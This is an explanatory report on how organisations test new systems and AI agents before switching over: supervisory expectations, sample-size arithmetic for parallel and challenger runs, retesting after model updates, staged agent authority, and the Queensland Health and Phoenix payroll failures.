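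According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document before deployment what an agent is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to step in. The bank may then classify the use by factors such as whether a mistake is reversible and how much money is involved. A person might approve each action beforehand, or watch the agent with the power to stop it.

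The OCC considers the principles of model risk management useful for agents but thinks they need adapting, because agents can give different answers to the same question and suppliers may update them continuously. Parallel outcomes analysis is fairly easy to adapt. When the supplier releases a new version, the bank can give the old and new versions the same 500 disputes several times each and see whether the new one makes more mistakes. Before signing the contract, the bank should get the supplier to agree that the bank can delay the update until it has the results.

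The framework covers rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. A parallel run provides only weak evidence about such rare events. If an agent sends a large payment to the wrong account once in every 20,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has only about a 5% chance of including such a mistake. The bank would need 60,000 cases for a 95% chance. A $500 cap on any payment the agent can make by itself limits the loss immediately, and testers can confirm in an afternoon that the cap works.

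### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It is aimed at banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it could cover an agent that decides between a refund and a refusal, although the authority did not write it with agents in mind. The authority expects independent validation, and its list of monitoring tests includes benchmarking and parallel outcomes analysis, both of which a bank can do without letting a challenger make live decisions.

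Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published a revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, banks have the 2017 guideline. The revised definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods that process data to generate results, and an agent's underlying model easily fits that description. OSFI expects models to be reviewed before deployment and monitored afterwards, with the amount of work depending on each model's risk. A parallel run would be one way to produce evidence for the review.

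The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has addressed AI agents most explicitly. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, which name both generative AI and AI agents. Under the proposal, an institution would list its uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards would depend on the rating. A challenger or a parallel run could supply part of that testing.

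For an agent that settles card disputes, a bank would need to prepare roughly the following before the agent goes live.

| Country | What the bank should be able to show | How a parallel or challenger test would help |
|---|---|---|
| United States | That the agent complies with existing law and that its controls suit the harm it could do | It isn't an official requirement, but the results would answer an examiner's questions about testing |
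| Britain | If the agent counts as a model, that independent staff have validated it and can restrict its use | The validators can compare its decisions with those of the present process |
| Canada, from May 2027 | A risk rating for the agent, and a review to match, before deployment | The reviewers can use its results on real disputes as evidence |
| Singapore, under the 2025 proposal | An entry in the list of AI uses, a rating, and tests and human oversight to match | It can show how often people would have had to correct the agent |

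The supervisors let the bank choose the number of test cases and the acceptable error rate. A bank that tests its agent on 2,000 disputes and accepts up to 20 wrong decisions therefore has to explain both figures. Its explanation will be more believable if an independent reviewer approved them before the test began.

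## Setting the length of the run

Supervisors let a bank choose how many cases to test, and most other companies have no supervisor. The run has to cover the events that matter in the organisation's year, supply enough cases for a conclusion, and last until late results come in. Every extra month costs money because the organisation is running two processes to do the same work. These requirements can lead to very different lengths. A payroll office may have 10,000 payslips to compare after one pay day but still be nine months away from the annual bonus, while a lender may need years to collect enough defaults.

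### Ordinary months or difficult ones

Payroll specialists disagree about which periods to compare. Owen McGivney, a consultant writing in Mastering SAP, recommends two or three pay periods, preferably typical ones. A back-dated pay award makes differences harder to trace, so he would keep such a month out of the first comparison and test the award separately. Pitch N Hire, a software seller, argues in *How do you run your first payroll cycle in new software?* that one period with a joiner, a leaver, a pay revision and an off-cycle payment usually beats several quiet ones, because new software will easily reproduce a simple month.

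Both mainly describe replays of months already paid through the old system, although payroll staff usually call these parallel runs. Their advice differs because replaying several periods reveals different faults from replaying one complicated period.

Running in parallel for several periods helps because staff rarely find every fault at once. Badly converted data cause many of the early differences, and staff may not see a configuration fault until they have resolved those. Mastering SAP expects net pay to match for about 85% of employees by the end of the first run, which in a company of 10,000 leaves about 1,500 mismatches to resolve. Consecutive periods also show whether the new system carries running totals forward. In the article's British example, the tax year starts in April, so April's payroll uses no totals from earlier months. Even a very complicated April therefore couldn't reveal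 a fault in carrying totals forward, but May and June could.

A complicated period helps because it includes pay rules that don't apply in a quiet month. An office can get both benefits by replaying two ordinary consecutive months to find and fix the common faults, and then the most complicated month of the past year. This plan is probably compatible with the advice in both sources. Mastering SAP tells readers to list the events missing from their chosen periods and test them in other ways, and Pitch N Hire recommends that any second period cover what the first missed.

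A parallel run needs to cover more than one period when people have to explain the change between periods. American banks set aside an allowance for expected loan losses under an accounting standard called CECL. Texas Bankers Association's *Running CECL In Parallel* (2022) advises banks to run the approval process for two to four quarters and look closely at what the approval committee thinks caused each change in the allowance. A run of that length gives the committee one to three changes to explain.

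A live run is a poor way to test annual events. Suppose an office pays people every two weeks, or 26 times a year, and runs both systems for three consecutive periods. If it starts at a random point in the year, the run has a 3 in 26 chance, or about 11.5%, of including any given annual event. If the payroll has ten such events, the run will include about one of them on average. Doubling the run to six periods raises the chance to only 23%, and the office would have to run both systems for a full year to be sure of including them all. It can instead replay last December's bonus and last July's pay award in a few days each.

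### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an AI agent processes 3,000 invoices without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails rarely may get through 3,000 cases by luck. If it fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

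(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean cases, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a run that long would be clean no more than 5% of the time.

A company can use the same arithmetic to work out how long it must wait for a rare type of case. If one invoice in 2,000 is in a foreign currency, the company needs about 6,000 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But one is too few to test how well the system handles them. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate on foreign-currency invoices is below 1%, the company needs 300 of them without a failure. That would take about 600,000 invoices in all, or ten years at 5,000 a month.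 The company should therefore collect foreign-currency invoices from its archive and replay them.

A few failures raise the limit more than people may expect. With one failure, the limit is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so the company needs about 4,740 cases to support the same 0.1%. Suppose a bank tests an agent on 2,000 disputes and accepts up to 20 wrong decisions. If exactly 20 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the 95% limit is about 1.5%, so passing the test doesn't guarantee an error rate of 1% or less.

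A test that allows no failures can also reject a good agent. Suppose the company wants a failure rate below 0.1%, and the agent's true rate is 0.05%. The agent has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. If the test instead had 19,500 cases and allowed up to 12 failures, this agent would pass about 81% of the time, while an agent that fails 0.1% of the time would be no more likely to pass than before. The company has to decide whether lowering the risk of rejecting a good agent is worth running more than six times as many cases.

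### Telling two default rates apart

A live split needs far more cases, because the bank must distinguish one failure rate from another. Suppose 4.0% of one model's loans default and 3.5% of the other's. The bank accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting this half-point difference (80% power).

The observed gap between the groups will vary by chance. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, which for two default rates p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ loans, is

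√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For 5% significance and 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 come from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. If the gap is half a percentage point, the standard error can be no more than about 0.18 points. With equal groups, each needs about 22,660 loans. A bank that makes 2,000 loans a month would take 23 months to make the roughly 45,320 loans needed for both groups.

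A smaller share for the challenger means fewer loans in its group but a much longer test. The table assumes that the challenger has the lower default rate.

| Challenger's share | Loans from the challenger | Loans in total | Months at 2,000 loans a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,900 | 119,400 | 60 |
| 20% | 13,600 | 68,100 | 34 |
| 30% | 15,800 | 52,600 | 26 |
| 50% | 22,700 | 45,300 | 23 |

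If the challenger has the higher rate, a 10% split takes even longer, because the challenger's group needs 13,200 loans and the run lasts 66 months in all. Raising the share to 30% achieves most of the time saving, and raising it to 50% saves only about three more months. A 10% share therefore works for catching a bad challenger early, but it is a slow way to prove that a good one is slightly better.

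The size of the gap between the two rates affects the length of the run more than how the loans are split. If the rates were 4.0% and 3.0%, an equal split would need only about 5,300 loans in each group, which the bank would make in less than six months. Before starting, the bank should ask how large a difference would justify replacing the champion. If a difference of half a percentage point wouldn't cover the cost of the new software, the bank has no reason to run a two-year test to detect it.

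### Adding the outcome delay

The 23 months cover only the time needed to make the loans. If the bank counts defaults in the first year of each loan, it must wait another 12 months after making the last one, which brings the total to 35 months for the equal split and 72 for the 10% split.

A larger bank making 20,000 loans a month would fill both groups in about ten weeks but still wait a year for the outcomes. Similarly, if a company tests an agent on customer complaints and wants to know whether customers buy again within 90 days, it has to wait 90 days for the last customer, whether it collects 5,000 complaints in a week or in six months.

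Managers will want to look at the results before the run ends. If they check at five evenly spaced points and stop the first time the difference is significant at 5%, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Planning the five checks in advance and requiring a significance level of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall chance at 5%. Early signs, such as a missed second payment, are useful for stopping a challenger that is doing badly. They are weaker grounds for promoting one, because a challenger that is better than the current model at screening out people who never pay may be no better at identifying those who will lose their jobs in ten months.

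By the time a six-year test ends, the bank may have changed its prices or products, and the developers will probably have a better challenger. A bank that can't get an answer soon enough to use it should test for a larger difference or give the challenger a larger share. If neither is acceptable, it has to decide with less certainty and keep monitoring after the switch.

### What another month costs

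Mastering SAP warns that payroll departments often have too few staff to run the old payroll and work on the new one at once, which can mean long days, nights or weekends. Entering data twice also makes the comparison less reliable. If clerks key 10,000 items a month into each system and mistype 0.5% of them, each system will contain about 50 mistakes, and typing alone will produce about 100 differences a month to investigate. The article advises against running both systems after cutover, partly because staff can't keep two sets of entries identical for long.

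A rough calculation can show when to stop. Suppose another month of parallel running costs $40,000, and the team believes it has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would cost $250,000 after cutover. The expected saving is about $25,000, which is less than the month costs. If a replay of the December bonus costs $8,000 and has the same chance of revealing such a fault, the replay is worth doing. The probabilities are guesses, but writing them down makes the team name the fault it is still looking for.

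In a live split, the larger cost may come from the weaker model's decisions during the test. Suppose each default loses the bank $5,000. In the equal split above, the weaker model makes 22,660 loans and causes about 113 extra defaults, which cost about $570,000 whether that model is the champion or the challenger. The 10% split reduces this cost to about $330,000 if the challenger is worse, but raises it to about $2.7 million if the challenger is better, because the champion makes about 107,500 loans at the higher default rate during those 60 months.

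### How long banks ran their own capital models

American bank regulators require a parallel run before a large bank can use its own models to calculate the capital it must hold against losses. The rule, published online as the eCFR's *Qualification process*, requires the run to last at least four consecutive quarters. During the run, the bank reports its capital ratios to the regulator each quarter, but the standard calculation still sets its minimum capital. The run can last longer than a year because the bank's models and systems must also meet the rule's requirements "to the satisfaction of the OCC". On a plain reading, a bank that falls short in the third quarter must restart the four quarters.

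In practice, the run took much longer. The rule took effect on 1 April 2008, and a bank could start its run at the beginning of any quarter (OCC, 2008). The first eight banking groups finished almost six years later, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014). Seven of the 15 banks that had to use the rule were still in their runs at the end of March 2014. Bank of America finished in September 2015 (Federal Reserve, 2015), and American Banker reported that it was the last of the globally important US banks to win approval. PNC, a large regional bank, started on 1 January 2013. In its 2015 annual report (*Form 10-K*), PNC described its run as "now in its fourth year" and said that all other US banks had also taken several years.

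One reason was that the regulators were approving complicated models with no correct answer to check them against. *Case Study on the Basel II Implementation in the United States* (Wan, 2015), a student thesis, cites an FDIC comparison in which seven banks' risk weights for similar home loans ranged from 1% to over 70%. A risk weight is the share of a loan's value that counts when a bank calculates its capital. With an 8% capital requirement, $100 million of mortgages would need $80,000 of capital at a 1% weight and $5.6 million at 70%. With no contract to consult, the regulators had to examine each bank's data and assumptions.

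The models and the rule also changed during the runs. Bank of America (2015) disclosed that it was modifying its internal models and estimated that the changes would put its main capital ratio at about 9.3%. In November 2014 the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC proposed corrections to the rule, "largely driven" by what they observed while reviewing the runs. Wan also cites political causes, including divided regulators and a lack of political will.

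In the summer of 2013, the trade-press article *Still no end in sight for US banks' parallel run* found that the banks had "no clear exit in sight". The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) agreed that regulators should not give approval lightly, but called the period "protracted". Banks still in the run had no separate capital charge for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed systems, so investors couldn't properly compare their capital ratios with those of foreign banks.

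Even the long runs did not fully test the capital models, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. A few calm years test a bank's data and procedures much better than they test those estimates. The regulators could not control when a recession would come, so waiting longer for its own sake would have added little. An organisation that sets a minimum length and lets someone else decide what counts as satisfactory should also set dates on which that person must list what is still missing.

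### Canada's shorter rollout

Canada, by contrast, cut about three years from the schedule for its federal payroll conversion in January 2026. The government had planned to replace Phoenix with Dayforce by 2034. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, it shortened the schedule partly to avoid the complexity and cost of operating two pay systems for several years. The supplier's support for Phoenix could end as early as 2036, so finishing around 2031 also leaves about five years to deal with delays instead of two.

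For most of this dual operation, each employee would have been paid from either Phoenix or Dayforce, because departments would have moved in waves. The government would have paid for both systems without getting a second payslip to compare, so this would not have been a parallel run. A shorter rollout can therefore save a great deal of money without shortening the comparison of the two systems.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (2026) warned that the new schedule "significantly reduces" the time to clear the backlog of pay transactions and prepare departments. The backlog fell from 410,270 transactions in April 2023 to 233,653 in September 2025, or by about 6,100 a month. At that pace, the government would clear the rest in late 2028. In the last six months of that period, the backlog fell by about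 12,100 a month, and at that pace the government would finish in spring 2027. But two-thirds of the remaining transactions were more than a year old, and old cases may be harder to resolve.

The decision is reasonable if the government schedules each wave according to the state of its departments' records. Treating the new end date as fixed and moving departments with errors still in their records would be much riskier, especially as the government has published a match rate for only one of its comparisons.

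### Repeated trials and clustered errors

Testers often run each case several times to see how consistent an AI agent is. If the agent handles a certain disputed invoice correctly 90% of the time, a single trial will probably succeed, but ten trials have a 65% chance of including at least one failure.

Ten trials on each of 300 invoices give less information than one trial on each of 3,000. Results on the same invoice tend to be alike, because an easy invoice is easy every time. A common correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per case and r is the correlation between results on the same case. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 results count as about 545 independent ones, and a test with no failures puts the failure rate below roughly 0.55% instead of 0.1%. If the agent always gives the same result on the same invoice, r is 1 and the results count as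 only 300. A company that sees no failures can't estimate r from its own test, so the cautious choice is to count only the different invoices.

The agent can also get different invoices wrong for the same reason. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 60 suppliers, 50 from each, and the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the supplier's layout. If the agent misreads one supplier's dates, it may get all 50 of that supplier's invoices wrong. The test then contains about 60 independent cases, and a run with no errors shows only that the agent misreads the layouts of fewer than about 5% of suppliers. One invoice from a new supplier adds more evidence than another 50 from a supplier already tested.

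Errors can also cluster in time. If the order database is slow on the last afternoon of the month, the agent might approve 40 invoices without seeing the orders. A company that collects all its cases in one busy week could miss all of these errors. Spreading the same number of cases over two month-ends takes little more checking and makes the company much more likely to catch them.

### When a change restarts the clock

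The arithmetic assumes that the agent stays the same throughout the run. Suppose it makes a mistake on case 2,500, and the company rewrites its instructions. The 2,499 correct results came from the old instructions, so the company needs 3,000 new clean cases to support its 0.1% limit. If it had left the agent alone and counted the mistake, it would have needed 2,240 more cases, for a total of 4,740. Correcting the agent is usually worth the extra 760 cases. But the company can't correct the agent, leave the mistake out of the count and still include the earlier successes.

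A new underlying model is a bigger change, and suppliers release new models often. A company that processes 1,000 invoices a week needs three weeks to reach 3,000 cases, so it would never finish a run if it adopted a new model every two weeks and restarted each time.

The company should treat a new model as a new challenger, because relying on the old model's results isn't safe. A new model may be better on average and still fail on invoices that the old one handled correctly. If it reads faint scans better but overlooks credit notes, for example, the old model's 3,000 clean cases won't show the problem.

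The company can limit disruption by keeping the tested version in service while the new one goes through its own replay and withheld run. It can also skip releases and test a replacement perhaps twice a year, unless the supplier withdraws the old version or has to fix a security fault. Smaller changes don't always require a complete restart.

| Change | What to repeat | Does the count of live cases restart? |
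|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | The full replay and the withheld run | Yes, for all work |
| New instructions | The full replay | Yes, unless the instructions apply only to a separate type of case |
| A tool returns different data | The replay of every case that uses the tool | Yes, for those cases |
| A lower limit on payments | A check that the limit works, and that staff can handle the extra referrals | No, for payments still within the limit |

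The company needs some new cases for each replay. If staff rewrote the instructions until the agent passed the same 500 invoices, passing them again would mainly show that staff had fitted the instructions to those invoices. Staff can keep the 500 to check that old faults haven't returned, and use untested invoices to estimate the failure rate.

A supplier may alter a model or a tool without notice and without changing its name. Running a small fixed set of cases every week can reveal such changes. Suppose the agent normally gets about 4 of 200 difficult invoices wrong, and one week it gets 15 wrong. Chance would hardly ever produce such a jump. The company should stop counting, find out what changed, and discard any results collected since the last normal check.

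## Deciding to switch over and keeping a way back

Even a long parallel run usually ends with some unresolved differences, and someone has to decide whether to switch anyway. Queensland Health, which runs the Australian state's public hospitals, made this decision badly when it replaced its payroll system in 2010, as did the Canadian government when it introduced its Phoenix payroll system in 2016. Both went ahead despite clear warnings that the new system wasn't ready.

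### Writing the criteria and choosing who applies them

Go-live criteria are the conditions the new system must meet before cutover. The organisation should write them down before the parallel run starts, for the same reason it fixes tolerances in advance. "The payroll is stable" is a poor criterion because two people can look at the same results and disagree about it. A better criterion is that the new system would have paid no more than 20 of 10,000 employees the wrong amount in each of the last two complete payroll runs.

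The project team should then list the unresolved differences in order of the harm they would do. For a company with 10,000 employees, the list might begin like this.

| Unresolved difference | Employees affected | Harm after cutover | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some new starters are missing from the payment file | 12 | They receive no pay | Correct before cutover |
| The night allowance is too low | 30 | Each is about $200 short | Correct before cutover, or adjust by hand |
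| Payslips show an old job title | 900 | Some employees telephone the office | Accept, and correct within a month |
| Tax differs by up to two cents | 4,000 | Almost none | Accept |

If the team sorted the list by the number of employees affected, the tax rounding would come first and the 12 unpaid people last.

Someone also has to add up the time that manual workarounds take. Adjusting 30 payslips at 20 minutes each takes ten hours. One such workaround is manageable, but ten of that size would take 100 hours, and the office may have only two days between calculating the pay and sending the payment file.

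The person who decides whether to switch over should not belong to the team that built the system. After two years of work, that team is tired and wants to finish, and its reputation depends on the launch. The decision-maker should receive the testers' report directly rather than the team's summary. They also need a budget to keep the old system running for a few more months, because without it they can't realistically say no. The decision-maker may change a criterion that turns out to be badly written, but should record the reason and how many people the change could affect.

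### Rehearsing the return

Payroll staff rehearse a fallback by entering the latest changes into the old system, calculating everyone's pay and producing a payment file before the deadline. They may find that the job takes four days when they have only three, or that nobody can log in to the old system any more.

Returning to the old system gets harder every day after cutover if nobody keeps its records up to date. Suppose employees' records change 120 times per working day. If the clerks can enter 400 changes a day in the old system and have three days before the payment file is due, they can enter 1,200. Another 360 changes will arrive during those three days, so they can clear a backlog of at most 840, which builds up in seven working days. If the company pays people every two weeks, the backlog will pass that limit before the second payday.

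Keeping both sets of records up to date or hiring temporary clerks can give the company more time to go back to the old system. The decision paper should state the last date on which it can go back, and someone should review the results shortly before then. When going back will be impossible from the first day, as it nearly was for TSB, the organisation needs stronger evidence before cutover.

### How Queensland Health relaxed its tests

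*Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) reconstructs the decision in detail. The state government had appointed Chesterman, a retired judge, to investigate the project. Queensland Health paid about 78,000 people every fortnight through LATTICE, its payroll system since 1997. IBM was to replace LATTICE with SAP software for calculating pay and Workbrain for rosters. CorpTech, the government's central technology unit, managed the contract. The partners had planned to launch in 2008.

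They relaxed the speed test first. Each payroll needed a long run on Sunday and another on Monday, which the finished system was supposed to complete in 12 and 8 hours. The test left out back-dated pay adjustments, so its limits were stricter, at 8 and 6 hours. On 10 December 2008 the steering committee learned that the Sunday run had taken 8 hours 34 minutes and the Monday run more than 10 hours. It decided that IBM had passed "half" of the test.

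IBM later reported a run of under 8 hours, but the Monday run was still too slow when the committee let the project proceed on 23 December. Passing the test was a condition of the contract, so the state could have insisted on a fresh start. Chesterman called its failure to do so "a grave error".

User acceptance testing, in which an organisation checks the system on realistic work, began in January 2009 and took four rounds. The test plan graded defects from 1, a fault that stopped everything, to 4, a cosmetic one. Grade 2 included incorrect pay. Under the plan, the system could not enter or leave this stage with any defect of grade 1 or 2.

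The system entered the third round of testing with many grade 2 defects and the fourth with 11. In July 2009 the parties moved some grade 2 defects to grade 3, and the only reason in the briefing was that everyone had agreed. On 24 December they changed the contract so that the system could leave testing with grade 2 defects if there was a plan to manage them.

Testers recorded 2,422 defects over the four rounds. IBM objected that the number alone meant little, and witnesses on both sides thought that a fifth to a quarter of the defects were duplicates or false alarms. But Brett Cowan, who managed the fourth round for an outside testing firm, recorded about 1,000 in that round, and the tests covered only about 60% of the situations the payroll system would have to handle. If 800 of those defects were real and the untested 40% had a similar rate, there would be more than 500 others.

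Cowan's final report, dated 27 January 2010, gave Queensland Health the choice of postponing the launch for a full test of the whole system or accepting that an unknown number of faults would appear in live use. About five days earlier, the project board had let the system leave user testing.

David Manfield, an expert witness, told the inquiry that a project may regrade a defect, for instance when staff have a workaround, if the reasons are well documented and the board has considered them. He pointed out that someone still has to fix the defect, and the scale of the regrading in Queensland greatly concerned him. He said he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project" as Cowan's report.

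### What the payroll comparison covered

The Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), published three months after the launch, describes how extensively the project team compared the new payroll with LATTICE. In July 2009 the team compared individual pay for a 10% sample that included every type of employee. Two later tests compared only the averages of the fortnightly totals. After the first stage of testing, the two systems differed by A$1.2 million, even with adjustments. In February 2010 the difference was only A$30,000, but this test left out casual staff and overtime.

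The A$1.2 million difference is hard to judge without knowing which payroll total it belongs to. It would be about 0.6% of the whole fortnightly payroll of A$210 million, but nearly 6% of the pay of a typical 10% sample. The improvement to A$30,000 is misleading, since the later test omitted some of the hardest work. You also can't tell from comparing totals how many people the new system would have paid incorrectly. After the launch, casual staff reported significant problems with their rosters and pay.

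SAP recommended a full parallel pay run before the launch. The board refused because of the size and complexity of the task, and relied on comparing totals instead. By March 2010, eight months had passed since anyone had compared individual payslips, and programmers had changed the system many times. The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the team should at least have compared individual pay again for a sample of employees. The board's objection to a full run hardly applied to a sample, because the team had already compared one of about 7,800 people.

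### The launch and the first three pay runs

At 7 a.m. on 14 March 2010, the project board met by telephone and approved the launch. Its members came from Queensland Health, CorpTech and IBM, so IBM, as the supplier, and CorpTech, as the manager of IBM's contract, were helping to judge their own work. The board's brief stated that "predefined criteria have been met", but for user testing this was true only because the parties had changed the criteria in December.

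The first pay run began on 21 March. Jane Stewart, a senior CorpTech manager, considered it a success, although the service desk logged 151 incidents. Neither that run nor the speed test included back-dated adjustments, which began with the second run on 4 April. Overnight processing then slowed, Workbrain's performance got worse, and errors in the data passing between Workbrain and SAP grew faster than staff had expected.

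In the third run, which began on 18 April, an error stopped the payroll. CorpTech had to bring in two SAP experts to complete it, and Stewart testified that staff would otherwise have gone unpaid. Workbrain also displayed false messages, sometimes showing that a roster had gone through when it had not, so the employee's hours never reached the payroll. Many people received no pay, and even more received the wrong amount.

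Queensland Health had no contingency plan for the cutover and no exception reports for the first pay run. Exception reports list unusual results, such as an employee with no pay. Without them, payroll staff had no quick way to find employees with pay problems before payday.

At the same time, it moved roster processing from individual hospitals to regional centres, so payroll officers lost contact with the wards whose habits they knew. A manager might write "ML" ("morning late") on a roster to show a 10 a.m. start, and the people now entering the roster didn't know what it meant.

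IBM argued that changes like this one, rather than its software, explained the failures. Chesterman accepted that the changes had contributed but found that faults in the system had also played a part. Stewart counted 422 defect fixes in the years after the launch, and in her view the payroll did not become stable until about November 2011. The number of payroll staff rose from 650 to about 900, and reached 1,010 by May 2012.

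### The fear that LATTICE would fail

The people who approved the launch said waiting was dangerous too. LATTICE's supplier stopped supporting it in 2008. New wage agreements were difficult or impossible to build into it, and staff had to correct about 20% of payments every fortnight. An outside consultant rated the risk of failure as high in 2007, and the two people who knew the system best agreed with that rating. If LATTICE had collapsed, 78,000 people might have gone unpaid. Margaret Berenyi, who ran CorpTech and sat on the board, added that a delay would cost about A$1 million a month and that experienced project staff might leave.

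Chesterman rejected this defence, though he did not find that LATTICE was safe. He wrote that even if the risk was high, the board still had to weigh it calmly against Cowan's warnings and look seriously at ways to keep LATTICE going. Manfield summed up the project's attitude as "Plan A or die". Philip Hood, whose CorpTech team looked after LATTICE, testified that the team would have continued to support it, although the risk would have grown with time. Janette Jones, the payroll director, thought it could perhaps have lasted six more months, but she expected a delay to take up to two years.

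Chesterman knew how the launch had turned out, but his criticism concerns a comparison the board could have made at the time. Suppose an immediate launch had a 50% chance of serious trouble costing A$60 million, for an expected loss of A$30 million, and six months of repairs would have reduced that chance to 10%. Waiting would then have cost A$6 million for the delay plus an expected A$6 million for trouble after the later launch, which is A$18 million less than launching immediately. If a LATTICE failure would have cost A$30 million, waiting was still the better choice unless the chance of that failure was above 60%. Apart from the cost of the delay, these figures are invented, but the board needed estimates of this kind and didn't have them.

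A fragile old system is also a reason to prepare an emergency way to pay staff. Queensland Health could have arranged to repeat each employee's previous pay and correct it later. The amounts would have been wrong for many casual staff, but most people could have paid their rent. This plan would have helped whether LATTICE or its replacement failed, and made delaying the switch less frightening.

### Canada's Phoenix launch

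Canada launched Phoenix six years later, also with IBM as contractor. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces many of the problems to a decision in 2012. IBM had estimated that the software would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Rather than ask for more money, the executives in charge at Public Services and Procurement Canada removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of back-dated pay, and shortened the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two.

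The project's managers had planned to try Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to pay people. They called this a pilot, although it was closer to a parallel run. In June 2015 they cancelled it because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, which the trial should have measured, and because they couldn't reschedule it without delaying the launch. Auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions planned for the launch. Thirty were missing when departments started using Phoenix, and a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests and not been retested.

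In December 2015, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which supports the government as an employer, hired the consulting firm Gartner because departments were worried. On 11 February 2016, Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments that had simple pay and to keep the old system running in parallel. It rated the risk of Phoenix failing to pay people accurately and on time as critical. The executives went ahead 13 days later without considering this advice.

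Another firm, S.i. Systems, had concluded in January that Phoenix was ready. But the executives had authority over its reviewers and had approved their questions and their list of interviewees, and everyone on the list worked on the project. Even so, the reviewers expressed concern about the lack of detailed and tested contingency plans.

When the executives briefed the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, on 18 February, they left out significant problems that they knew about. The project's structure gave the deputy minister no independent source of information. Michael Ferguson, the Auditor General of Canada, doubted whether the executives fully understood the problems themselves. He testified at a hearing in June 2018 that nobody had documented the decision to launch (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *PACP Committee Meeting*, 2018).

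The contingency plan was untested and offered no real way to return to the old system. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff solved the problem.

By then the government had also lost many of the people who knew the old process. Between 2012 and early 2016, it moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and replaced about 1,200 pay advisers with 460. Many of the experienced advisers did not move. Before the change, each adviser handled an average of 184 employees' files. Under the plan, each would handle 200 at the new centre, and 400 once Phoenix was in use.

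In July 2015 the department knew that the advisers in Miramichi were managing only about 150 files each. Together they could handle 69,000 files, and they already had 92,000. The executives still transferred the remaining 92,000 files. At 150 files each, the centre would have needed about 1,230 advisers for all 184,000 employees, slightly more than the number of positions the government had eliminated. Eliminating those positions was the main source of the C$70 million a year that Phoenix was supposed to save. By June 2018 the government had increased its pay staff from 550 to more than 1,600.

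The first wave of 34 departments started on 24 February 2016, and the other 67 followed on 21 April. Auditors later calculated that 30% of employees had errors in their pay on 6 April, 15 days before the second wave. A year later the figure was 51%. Launching in waves protects the later groups only if someone measures the first wave's results in time and has the power to stop the second.

### Would a longer run have helped?

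The Auditor General of Canada (2018) asked, in a message introducing the audit, why nobody had stopped the project and reassessed it. In Queensland, more evidence would probably not have been enough. The parties had already seen the payroll system fail its speed test and its conditions for user testing, and each time they accepted the result or changed the condition. Three more months of testing under the same board might have ended the same way.

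A fuller comparison, covering two consecutive fortnights and including casual staff, overtime and back-dated adjustments, would probably have exposed several of the faults that appeared in April. It would also have shown how many people were at risk, which the board's own list of risks did not. A board would find it harder to accept a finding that 5% of employees, or 3,900 people, would receive the wrong pay than to accept 26 serious defects that come with a management plan. But comparing payslips would not have shown whether Workbrain could cope with heavy daily use, or whether staff at the regional centres could read the rosters.

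Canada had made no such comparison, so even a short parallel run would have been valuable. But the department responsible for the launch already had enough evidence to delay it. In January 2016, departments reported that errors in the transferred data put hundreds of employees at risk of receiving incorrect pay or none. The pay advisers' workload alone showed that there were too few of them. A parallel run might have missed that shortage, because late data entry by advisers would affect both systems alike. It would also have given more work to advisers who were already behind.

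In both projects, the most senior officials did not get the full written warning. In July 2009 Tony Price, who led Queensland Health's project team, signed a long memorandum to the health minister about the project's problems, including the poor quality of the new system, but his superiors did not send it on. One of them instead briefed the department's director-general orally, and the two men later disagreed about how much he had said. After Phoenix, the Auditor General of Canada recommended mandatory independent reviews at each decision to proceed, with the conclusions going to the deputy minister. Reviews also have to come early enough to act on, and Gartner's came less than two weeks before the launch.

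Queensland's board pressed on mainly because it was afraid to keep relying on LATTICE, while the Phoenix executives were trying to keep to a budget and a timetable. But long before the final decision, both organisations had made it hard to wait, Queensland by not securing better support for LATTICE and Canada by letting its pay advisers go.

### Giving an agent authority in stages

A company can give an AI agent authority in stages. Each increase is a small cutover that needs its own go-live criteria and a decision by someone outside the team that built the agent. For supplier invoices, the stages might be as follows.

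| Stage | What the agent may do | What triggers a return to the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose payments, which an employee approves | The company stops using the agent if employees have to correct more than 5% of its proposals in a week |
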